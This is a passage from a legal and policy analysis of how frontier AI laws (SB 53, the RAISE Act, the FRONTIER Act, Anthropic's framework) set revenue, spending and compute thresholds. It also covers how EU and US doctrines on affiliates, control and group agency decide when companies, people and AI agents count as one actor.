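State legislators chose a mixed design that combines compute with revenue rather than research spending. When California's SB 53 reached the state Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it had no revenue test and defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. In its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in yearly revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. In a second analysis that September, also titled *SB 53*, the committee listed an increase to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

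The September version also has two tiers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

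When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A revenue threshold does not address that risk, but the July version of SB 53 at least included a procedure for responding to it. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the leaders, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal, but could not add those developers to the definition without a new law. The September amendments replaced the Attorney General's role in setting the bill's scope with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. These may propose criteria based on capability, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

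New York made a similar change. The earlier text of its RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for frontier models in total. The amended act instead uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. A laboratory that had spent $200 million training frontier models but had sold nothing would have been a large developer under the earlier text, but is in the lower tier under the amended act.

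### What revenue measures

Whether revenue is a sensible choice depends on the threshold's purpose. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report that SB 53 was meant to implement, compare four types of threshold and recommend starting from the type that matches the policy's aim.

| Type of threshold | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field | Assessment by Bommasani and colleagues |
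|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees, revenue | US workplaces with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | Generally undesirable in generic form |
| Cost | Training compute, money spent on training | US pollution permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year | Not to be used alone |
| Model | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
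| Impact | Number of users | EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers of open models may not know the figure |

They also ask whether outsiders can check the measurement. An earlier New York law on AI let each company decide whether it was covered, and many never complied. Revenue is fairly easy to check because companies already keep accounts that an auditor can examine.

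Bommasani and colleagues have two doubts about developer thresholds. The first is that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, as DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. The second is that a threshold on company size could cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid the second problem because a company must also have trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid it by counting only spending on AI research. Bommasani and colleagues warn about customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so their warning applies less to a threshold on AI research spending than to one on revenue.

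Revenue is a reasonable measure if the aim is to spare startups, since a company with $500 million in sales can afford staff to write safety plans. It also roughly indicates how widely customers use the company's products, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do. The law firm Cravath (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first fundraising round, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. The amount raised is almost fifteen times the revenue threshold in California and New York, but none of it counts because investment is not revenue. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, which can give a developer a great deal of influence without comparable revenue. If such a developer trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would remain in the lower tier until its and its affiliates' combined revenue passed $500 million in a calendar year.

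The gap is widest for a laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research and sells nothing. SB 53 requires the short public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so this laboratory would not have to publish one. It also would not have to send the state summaries of internal risks, because that duty applies only to large frontier developers. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and its safety staff would have whistleblower protection. But the state would have no regular source of information about a model that might be as capable as any on the market.

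### Spending returns in the federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they introduced the main bill on frontier AI in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which relies mainly on spending instead of revenue.

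The bill has three tiers. The lowest covers frontier developers, which the bill defines by 10^26 operations, as California does. A frontier developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The corresponding thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. AI development includes training, modification, security and evaluation. Accounting choices do not affect the spending total, so a company cannot lower it by spreading the cost of chips over several years. A large developer would have to publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a very large developer would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether it manages its risks adequately.

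The large tier's spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The calculation repeats on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company would enter a tier sooner than under California's calendar-year rule. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praises the link to research investment because it leaves startups alone.

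Yet the bill would not fully close the gap that revenue thresholds leave for developers that earn little, because a developer has to pass both a spending and a revenue threshold. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion in three years and earned $40 million would not be a large developer. One that had spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would not be a very large developer, and so would not need the licensed assessor. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though it must consider advances in algorithms when setting them, which would usually justify lowering a compute or spending threshold.

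Anthropic's proposals treat revenue and spending as alternatives. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Income from other businesses would not count toward the revenue test. A laboratory with only $40 million in revenue that spent $6 billion evenly over three years would pass the spending test at $2 billion a year, and would be covered if its model was large enough. The framework adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal with a revenue threshold of about $100 million, so Anthropic's figure has risen fivefold,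 as California's did.

Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. The company told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in its framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, also says the draft puts the framework's ideas into legislative form, and it lists the framework's revenue and spending thresholds. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the same thresholds but describes the rules as applying to models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers pass one of them. The framework applies the rules to the developer, which leaves more room for duties concerning security and staff.

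None of this is law yet. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, consider it unclear what form federal action on AI will now take. If passed in its present form, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing obligations of this kind. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws it is aimed at.

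### Companies A and B on their own

The table applies these monetary thresholds to companies A and B separately, leaving out their shared owner. It assumes that all revenue comes from AI and that the figures have been steady for three years.

| Rule | Money line | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | AI research above $1 billion a year | $600 million | $500 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, upper tier | Revenue above $500 million a year | $300 million | $250 million |
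| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research above $1 billion a year | $300 million; $600 million | $250 million; $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development of at least $1 billion over 36 months | $900 million; $1.8 billion | $750 million; $1.5 billion |

Neither company reaches the financial thresholds in the first three rows. Under Anthropic's framework, those thresholds determine whether the companies are covered, because both have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

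Both companies easily exceed the FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds and fall outside it only because neither has used 10^26 operations itself. B's position is less secure than A's because the bill's sentence on training that a developer applies to a preceding model is unclear, and nearly the same as the one in California's law. If A's operations count towards B's model, B is a large frontier developer on its own.

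## When several companies count as one

Companies A and B fall below most of the monetary thresholds when counted separately. But one owner holds 55 percent of A and all of B, and together the companies earn $550 million and spend $1.1 billion on AI research each year. Whether a law combines the two companies' figures depends on its aggregation rule. Most aggregation rules are based on control, roughly the power to decide what a company does, but they differ on how much power counts as control and who has to prove it. They also come from different fields of law, so the same two companies can be one actor for one purpose and two for another.

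### Affiliates in California and New York

SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. In the definition that Counsel Stack reproduces, an affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", either directly or through intermediaries. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. They cover a developer's parent, its subsidiaries and its sister companies, which are companies controlled by the same owner.

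SB 53 does not define control or set an ownership percentage for it. Its definition of an affiliate closely resembles the one in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405. That rule describes control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. A California court could use that description, though SB 53 does not require it to. Under that description, a 55 percent shareholder would normally have control, because a majority of the votes elects the board. But a 55 percent shareholder whose shares carried no votes might not have control, and a smaller shareholder could have it through a contract.

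The California definition contains no presumption for or against control. A developer decides for itself which companies are its affiliates, and the state's Attorney General would have to prove control in any later suit for a penalty. That could be hard, because the best evidence, such as shareholder agreements and board minutes, is in the companies' files.

New York's regulator will have more information about who owns developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a large frontier developer must file a statement naming certain beneficial owners, meaning the people or companies that ultimately own it, and renew it at least every two years. Only large developers have this duty, so one that wrongly leaves out its sister company's revenue and thinks it is below the threshold would file nothing. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department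 of Financial Services, also has broad power to make rules and might use it to explain what control means. The department already supervises insurers, and New York insurance law presumes control at 10 percent of the voting shares.

A and B together earn $550 million, which is above the $500 million threshold in both states. This has no effect yet, because A has used only 8×10^25 operations and is not a frontier developer. If A trains its model with another 3×10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1×10^26, it becomes a frontier developer. The $250 million earned by its sister company, B, then puts A in the upper tier, whereas A's own $300 million would leave it in the lower tier.

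A combined total of $550 million is close enough to the threshold for accounting differences to matter. If B pays A $60 million a year to use its model, that payment counts as revenue for A, but the two companies together earn only $490 million from outsiders. Consolidated accounts, which present a group as a single business, leave out such internal sales. SB 53 refers to the gross revenues that a developer and its affiliates "collectively had", which could mean either figure.

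The timing of a takeover can also matter. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, it became the parent of a frontier developer, so its revenue from launches and satellite internet now counts under SB 53. That revenue may have counted before, because Elon Musk led both companies, and if he controlled both, they were under common control. Whether it did probably made no difference for xAI, which had already bought the social network X, whose revenue was almost certainly above the threshold.

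If a company that had $5 billion in revenue last year buys a laboratory in February, the laboratory might become a large frontier developer at once, even with no sales of its own, because its new affiliate had that revenue in the preceding calendar year. Or it might have until next January, if only companies that were affiliates during the preceding year count. The first reading seems closer to the text. It also fits the purpose of a revenue threshold, since the buyer's money is available to the laboratory from the day of the purchase.

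### The undertaking in EU competition law

EU competition law applies to undertakings, which are economic units that may consist of several companies. The leading case on parent companies is *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009). The European Commission had fined four subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group Akzo Nobel, together with the parent, €20.99 million for taking part in a cartel. Akzo Nobel argued that its subsidiaries largely set their own commercial policy and that the Commission had to prove otherwise.

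The Court of Justice disagreed. A parent is liable for an infringement by a subsidiary that does not decide independently how to act on the market and in all material respects follows the parent's instructions. The parent then has decisive influence over the subsidiary and the two form one undertaking, so the Commission can fine the parent without showing that it took part in the infringement. If the parent owns 100 percent of the subsidiary, the Court presumes that it exercises decisive influence. The Commission then must prove only the ownership, and the parent must produce evidence that the subsidiary acts independently.

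Akzo Nobel wanted the Commission to supply signs of influence besides ownership, and wanted the inquiry limited to matters such as what the subsidiary sells and on what terms. It lost on both points. A court may consider any economic, organisational or legal link between the companies. The Commission defended the presumption by arguing that the companies have all the information about how they work internally. This is a good reason to place the burden on them, and it applies equally to an AI developer whose shareholder agreements are secret.

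The presumption also covers a parent that holds "almost all" of a subsidiary's capital, according to a press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union on related cartel cases. It does not extend to a bare majority, so the Commission would have to prove that the owner of A and B actually exercised decisive influence over A, of which it holds 55 percent. For B, the owner would have to rebut the presumption. California's definition does not distinguish between the two companies in this way.

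Liability can also run from parent to subsidiary. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) describes a claim by Sumal, a Spanish company that had acquired two trucks from a Daimler subsidiary in the late 1990s. The Commission later found that Daimler had colluded on prices with fourteen other truck makers. Sumal sued the subsidiary for €22,204.35, but a court in Barcelona rejected the claim because the Commission's decision had not mentioned the subsidiary.

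The Court of Justice held that such a claim is possible if the victim proves that economic, organisational and legal links unite the two companies, and that there is a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the subject of the infringement. Sumal could prove the specific link by showing that the cartel concerned the same products that the subsidiary sold. The Court calls the undertaking a "functional concept" because its boundaries depend on the conduct at issue.

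A group can therefore contain different undertakings for different purposes. A furniture company with the same owner as A and B would be their affiliate in California. Under *Sumal*, though, a victim of collusion over the price of AI models would struggle to recover damages from the furniture company, because selling furniture has no link to the infringement. The Californian approach makes sense for a threshold meant to measure resources, because money from furniture can pay for a safety team. The functional approach in *Sumal* is more accurate for identifying who takes part in AI development.

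### The undertaking enters the AI Act

In July 2026 the EU brought the term into its rules on who supervises AI. The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool built on a model. The AI Office supervises the providers of models, while national authorities supervise most systems. A company that makes both could therefore answer to two regulators for closely related technology. The Commission's proposal gave the AI Office sole responsibility for a system if its provider had also developed the model. But if one subsidiary in a group developed the model and another developed the chatbot, there would be two providers.

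Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, both wanted to cover that case, but with different wording. The European Parliament (2026) proposed to include providers "belonging to the same group of undertakings", while the Council preferred providers in the same undertaking. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) listed this difference among the points still open in April.

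In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Czechia said the meaning of "undertaking" in the Council's wording was unclear because the AI Act's article on fines uses the same word for a single offender. Italy warned that countries might interpret the word differently and that the AI Office and national authorities could then dispute who was responsible. It suggested that "group" might be a better word if the aim was to include every company within the same economic perimeter.

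The final text kept "undertaking". Under Article 75(1), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system if the system's provider and the model's provider belong to the same undertaking. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, certain systems that banks or police forces provide, and systems related to products with their own EU safety rules. The preamble cites coherence, clarity and effectiveness as the reasons for the change.

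Suppose company B builds a tutoring program on company A's model. The AI Office supervises the program if A and B belong to the same undertaking; otherwise, a national authority does. If a third company in that undertaking used the program to teach its own trainees, the AI Office would supervise that company too, but a school that bought the program would remain under national supervision.

"Undertaking" probably has its competition-law meaning here. The Court of Justice used that meaning for data-protection fines in *ILVA* (2025), holding that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. If the AI Office does the same, it can easily treat two wholly owned subsidiaries as one, but it may have to investigate how much influence the owner has over A. Parliament's wording might have been simpler to apply, because EU data-protection law defines a group of undertakings as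 a controlling undertaking and those it controls, which suggests that the power to control matters more than its actual use.

Article 75(1) determines who supervises a system, not how to add up compute. Even if A and B are one undertaking, the clause does not combine A's 8×10^25 FLOP with B's 3×10^25 or make A the provider of B's modified model. To treat A as the provider, the AI Office would still have to ask whether B had acted on A's behalf.

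### American tests for a single enterprise

American law usually presumes the opposite. Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU’s Akzo Nobel Case* contrasts the European judgment with the American principle that a parent company is presumed to be separate from its subsidiaries and not liable for their actions. Several fields of American law depart from this principle, each for its own reasons.

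In antitrust law, companies often want to count as one. The Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies that restrain trade, and to prove a conspiracy, a plaintiff has to show an agreement between separate economic actors. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they have the same interests and a single centre of decision-making. The Court did not decide what level of partial ownership, if any, would be enough.

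*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) limited this defence. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make hats, and a rival hat maker sued. The teams argued that they were a single entity when licensing their logos. The Supreme Court disagreed, because each team was a separately owned business with its own interests and could have competed with the others for licences. By the same logic, several AI developers would not become one actor simply by jointly owning a data centre or a licensing company.

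A revenue threshold reverses the incentive, because a group gains by appearing to be several companies. This gives regulators some leverage, since a company that has told an antitrust court that it and its sister company follow one owner's decisions would find it hard to argue in California that the two are not affiliates.

Labour law has a test that fits AI thresholds better, because it often decides whether a business is big enough for a law to apply. In *Radio and Television Broadcast Technicians v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a radio station's receipts were below the $100,000 a year at which the National Labor Relations Board took up cases against broadcasters. The Supreme Court accepted that the station and its sister companies formed an integrated enterprise, so their receipts counted together. The test's four factors are shared operations,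 shared management, common ownership and common control of labour relations. No single factor is decisive, and whoever wants the companies treated as one has to produce the evidence.

Federal rules on family leave, which generally cover private employers with at least 50 employees, use a similar test to count staff. For A and B, the test would consider facts that a shareholder register does not show, such as whether the same managers run both companies and whether researchers move between them. Relying on such facts makes the test hard to evade by changing who owns what, but it also makes the result hard to predict. That is a serious drawback for a company that wants to know before a training run which duties it will have.

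Banking law defines control more precisely. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it can vote at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares or control the election of most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after a hearing, that a company with a smaller stake has a controlling influence. Under its 2020 rules, it presumes control in some cases when a company has a stake as low as 5 percent and other strong ties to the bank, such as board seats or large business dealings. The law is meant to bring whoever controls a bank under supervision, so its test is broad enough to include companies whose control is doubtful.

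Export controls group companies by ownership alone. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed foreign companies to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Stakes held by different listed companies count together, so two stakes of 25 percent are enough. The exporter has to find out who owns its customer, and needs a licence if it cannot. After a trade agreement with China, the department suspended the rule through 9 November 2026. The rule was due to apply again the next day unless the department extended the suspension.

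### The 45 percent investor

The hardest company to classify is the investor that holds the other 45 percent of A and has $60 billion in revenue, because the results differ considerably from test to test.

| Test | A and B | A and its 45 percent investor |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Joined if the owner's majority gives it control of A | Joined only if the investor has control by contract or through special rights |
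| Undertaking in EU competition law | Joined if the owner exercises decisive influence over both, which the Court presumes only for B | Joined only if someone proves decisive influence |
| Single entity in US antitrust law | Unsettled, because the owner holds only 55 percent of A | Probably separate |
| Integrated enterprise in US labour law | Depends on shared management and operations | Separate unless the investor helps to run A |
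| Control in US banking law | Joined, since the owner is above 25 percent in both | Joined if the investor's shares carry votes |
| US export rule, if the shareholder is a listed company | Restrictions apply to both companies | Restrictions do not apply to A through this stake alone |

An ordinary 45 percent shareholder can be outvoted at every meeting, so the investor is probably not an affiliate under California's definition. That could change if A needed the investor's consent to adopt a budget or appoint a chief executive. This would usually count as joint control under EU merger law, because the investor could block the decisions that set A's strategy. The answer is less clear under a definition like the one in Rule 405, since the power to stop a decision is different from the power to make one. If the investor also supplied nearly all of A's chips and could withdraw them, it might have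 more influence over A than the majority owner does.

European courts have accepted that a minority shareholder can have decisive influence. In *Fuji Electric v Commission* (2011), the EU's General Court held a company responsible for a joint venture in which it owned 30 percent, after looking at the company's rights and its actual role in management. The investor in A could also have decisive influence, but the Commission would have to prove it.

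Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined such a relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied much of its computing power and had rights to use its technology. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, actual control of that policy, and a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. The CMA can investigate a move from one level to a higher one. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no merger it could investigate.

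The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, although the decision is sometimes read as a finding that the two companies are independent. The CMA had no power to act unless that influence had grown into control. An American regulator applying SB 53 would ask whether Microsoft controls OpenAI now, regardless of when that control began, and the CMA's reasoning suggests that as of early 2025 it did not. The answer doesn't affect whether OpenAI meets the revenue test, because its own sales are far above $500 million, but it would matter a great deal for a young laboratory with a similar backer.

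One EU rule on AI already takes minority stakes into account. The amended AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality-management system for high-risk AI, but not if they have "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under the EU's general definition of small businesses, a linked enterprise typically holds a majority of the votes, and a partner enterprise holds a stake of at least 25 percent without such a majority. A start-up with ten employees can therefore lose access to the simpler system because of a 30 percent shareholder that does not control it. The definition makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital companies and universities.

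To decide whether a company is small, the same definition counts all the staff and turnover of linked enterprises but only a proportional share for partners. Applied to A, this would add 45 percent of the investor's $60 billion revenue, or $27 billion, to A's own. Counting only a share would still put A in the upper tier, because A is $200 million below the $500 million threshold, which is a third of 1 percent of the investor's revenue. Almost any other way of counting part of a very large investor's revenue would do the same.

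Control is the better test for deciding whether to add an investor's revenue to a laboratory's. An investor without control has no obligation to pay for the laboratory's safety plan and may compete with the laboratory. Large technology companies also hold stakes in many AI start-ups, so a rule that counted every investor would remove much of the protection that the revenue threshold gives small companies. A powerful minority investor can still give a laboratory advantages. The laboratory can probably afford to write a safety plan, and it may get computing power on terms that an ordinary start-up could not. To keep track of these investors, a law could require developers, including those below the revenue threshold, to disclose them and any special rights they hold.

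### Dividing a company to stay below the line

If a law counts each company separately, developers have a reason to split into several companies. A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research could avoid a law that applies above $1 billion by setting up three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this objection to their spending threshold, and it applies to their sample wording, which covers "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates. Read literally, that wording would cover neither A nor B, although together they spend $1.1 billion.

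Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such schemes. They cite the integrated enterprise test and the control tests of banking law. They also cite veil piercing, which makes owners liable for what their company owes, and substantive consolidation, which lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of several companies. They expect similar techniques to work even better for AI, because only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, and it would be easy to notice if one of them tried to evade the rules.

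The doctrines about debt are weaker support than this suggests. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), one of the cases cited for veil piercing, a man had allegedly divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the complaint as it stood, because the law allows people to incorporate to limit their liability. In *In re Owens Corning* (2005), the example given for substantive consolidation, the court also refused to combine the companies and described the remedy as one for rare cases. Judges are cautious with both doctrines because creditors and shareholders rely on companies being separate.

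The labour and banking tests are a better model because legislators and regulators designed them to decide which businesses a law covers, and the tests do not require proof of fraud or abuse. A short clause on affiliates can give an AI law most of the same benefit. The three subsidiaries would then together count as $1.2 billion, and nobody would have to show why the developer had split up.

The argument from small numbers is more persuasive, at least for now. A developer that spends a billion dollars a year needs a great many chips and well-known researchers, and it cannot easily hide either by registering new companies. But noticing that a developer has split itself into several companies does not give a regulator the power to treat them as one. The Commerce Department put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its list of restricted companies in March 2023, but added six of its subsidiaries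 only in March 2025. Although Inspur was large and closely watched, the restrictions had applied only to listed companies, and its subsidiaries were legally distinct. The Affiliates Rule was meant to close this gap for every listed company at once.

The number of frontier developers is small but may grow. If it does, regulators will have more ownership structures to examine, and more of these will have ordinary explanations, such as a joint venture or a research subsidiary in another country. Motive would then be harder to prove, which is another reason to prefer a rule that does not depend on it.

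A clause on affiliates also has limits. The owner of the three subsidiaries could keep 40 percent of each and sell the rest to many small investors. A rule based on majority ownership would then no longer count the companies as one, but a rule based on control still might, because a 40 percent shareholder can often win every vote if the other shareholders are scattered and few of them take part. If the owner gave up control, treating the companies as separate would be reasonable unless they still followed a common plan.

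A more immediate gap is that California's clause does not add up affiliates' compute. A parent that wants a model of 1.2×10^26 operations could have one subsidiary do half the training and a sister company do the rest. If each company's compute counts separately, the group could contain no frontier developer, and the revenue test would then not apply even if the group had billions of dollars in revenue. The legislature could close this gap by requiring affiliates' compute to be added together when they work on the same model.

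## When people and machines form one agent

Rules on control determine which companies count together, but they treat each company as a single unit. Companies A and B consist of 40 people and several thousand AI agents, which run on a model rented from company D. If a law depends on what an organisation can do, or on who did something, it must specify which of these parts make up one actor. An economist, an anthropologist and two philosophers have given answers that lead to different conclusions about A and B.

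### Where direction gives way to purchase

The economist Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate production without them. Inside a firm, a worker moves to another department because a manager says so, not in response to a price. Coase's explanation is that using markets has a cost, since a buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces this series of contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying on the open market or leaving the work to another firm.

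Coase found much the same boundary in the English law of master and servant. An employer may tell a servant what to do and when and how to do it, whereas an independent contractor only has to deliver the agreed result.

By this test, the 40 employees plainly belong to A and B. The agents are harder to place, because A and B have no contract with them, only a service contract with company D. But Coase also described a buyer who contracts for a service in general terms and settles the details later. Once the buyer directs the resources within the limits of the contract, the relationship may amount to a firm. Rented agents fit this description well, because company D's terms of use set the limits and the staff of A and B decide from hour to hour what the agents do. The agents' work then belongs to A and B, while training the model and running the data centre remain D's business. A would instead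 be making a purchase if it paid a laboratory a fixed price for a finished report written by the laboratory's own agents.

Coase admitted that there is no hard and fast line, since a buyer can give more or less direction. This matters for AI agents because their instructions are becoming more general. An agent given a list of files to correct is closely directed, while one told only to make the model score higher by Friday has about as much freedom as a contractor.

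New technology can also move the boundary. Coase thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger by making it cheaper to manage people at a distance. He added in a note that most inventions also lower the cost of using markets, so the result depends on which cost falls more. Recent work on AI agents is divided on this point. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that efficient firms may shrink if agents make it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate with them and enforce agreements, although specialised records and governance requirements would keep some activities within one firm. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell complete AI products to a single profession, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting separate components was expensive, but agents can now do much of that work.

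*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect the opposite. Human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and would often rather not work, and neither limit obviously applies to software. The paper cites a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries. It is too early to tell which effect will be stronger, and both could occur in different industries.

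Legal rules can also move a firm's boundary. Coase gives the example of a sales tax, which encourages larger firms because it applies to exchanges between firms but not to the same exchanges within one firm. California's compute threshold encourages smaller ones, since it gives a developer close to 10^26 operations a reason to leave part of the training to a separate company.

Coase's test identifies who directs the work, but that party cannot always account for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that one organisation may have the model while another has the evidence needed for a review. If A instructs one of its agents and the agent causes harm, company D may hold the only complete record of what the agent did.

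### Thinking spread over people and instruments

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, drew the boundary around a task. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he observed the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks through a telescopic instrument. A colleague wrote the bearings down, and another drew each one as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No single sailor performed the whole computation, and the makers of the chart and the instruments had done part of it years before.

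The gyrocompass once failed as the ship was entering harbour, and the team had to correct each bearing by hand. After some confused attempts, the sailors settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic, which Hutchins says none of them had planned. He concluded that a team and its tools form a cognitive system whose abilities can differ from those of every member.

The same could happen at company B. Suppose a researcher suspects a fault in the training data and has 200 agents each check a portion. A program collects their findings, and a second researcher recognises the pattern. No single researcher or agent could have found the fault in the time available. Hutchins' unit therefore suits a threshold on what a whole organisation can do.

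This way of thinking suits a rule about responsibility much less well, because the system that found the fault includes company D's servers and arguably the volunteers who wrote the open-source software on them, and it disappears when the task is over. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the whole approach, arguing that a tool does not become part of someone's thinking just by affecting it. Legislators can leave that dispute alone, because a tester can measure what a team achieves with its tools without deciding whether the tools think.

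### Judgements that hold together

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has a view of how things are, has goals, and acts on both reasonably consistently. A company can meet this standard, unlike a crowd at a bus stop, but having consistent members is not enough.

Suppose three directors of company A have to decide whether to release a new model.

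| | The model can help make a weapon | If it can, A must delay the release | A must delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent. The second agrees that the model is dangerous but does not think the danger requires a delay, and the third thinks such a danger would require a delay but does not think the model is dangerous. The majority's answers, however, contradict one another, because the board believes by two votes to one that the model can help make a weapon, that a model with this ability must wait, and that this model need not wait.

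Changing how votes are counted would not solve the problem, because List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet four conditions together for questions linked like these. The procedure would have to accept any consistent set of individual views, always produce a complete and consistent group view, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule from the members' answers to that question alone. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions. For example, the board could vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows, but it would then delay the release even though two of its three directors oppose a delay. List and Pettit therefore treat a group agent as more than a summary of its members, since its view on a question can differ from the majority's.

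Copies of an AI model have the same difficulty. Developers often have a model answer a question many times and then take the most common answer. If they do this separately for each of several linked questions, the chosen answers can contradict one another even when each run was consistent. So thousands of copies of one model are not automatically one agent. They need a way to check each new decision against earlier ones, such as a shared plan, a common record, or a human or software manager.

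A and B would form one group agent if the same people set a plan for both and the agents' results fed into decisions that bound both companies. They would be two if A's side could decide to release a model while B's side worked on the assumption that nobody would release one. The owner's 55 percent stake in A does not determine whether they are one agent or two. Even a single company can fail to be one group agent if its departments work against each other.

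Coherence is a poor threshold because it depends on internal evidence, comes in degrees and can change with a new chief executive. It could still help a regulator answer narrower questions, such as whether A and B were "acting in concert" under New York's law.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends the analysis to AI systems, which, like corporations, are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. Both raise the question of whether some human is always responsible for what they do. List tentatively argues that either could itself be responsible if it could form moral judgements and act on them. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers built them to work as moral agents or someone agreed to take on the liability.

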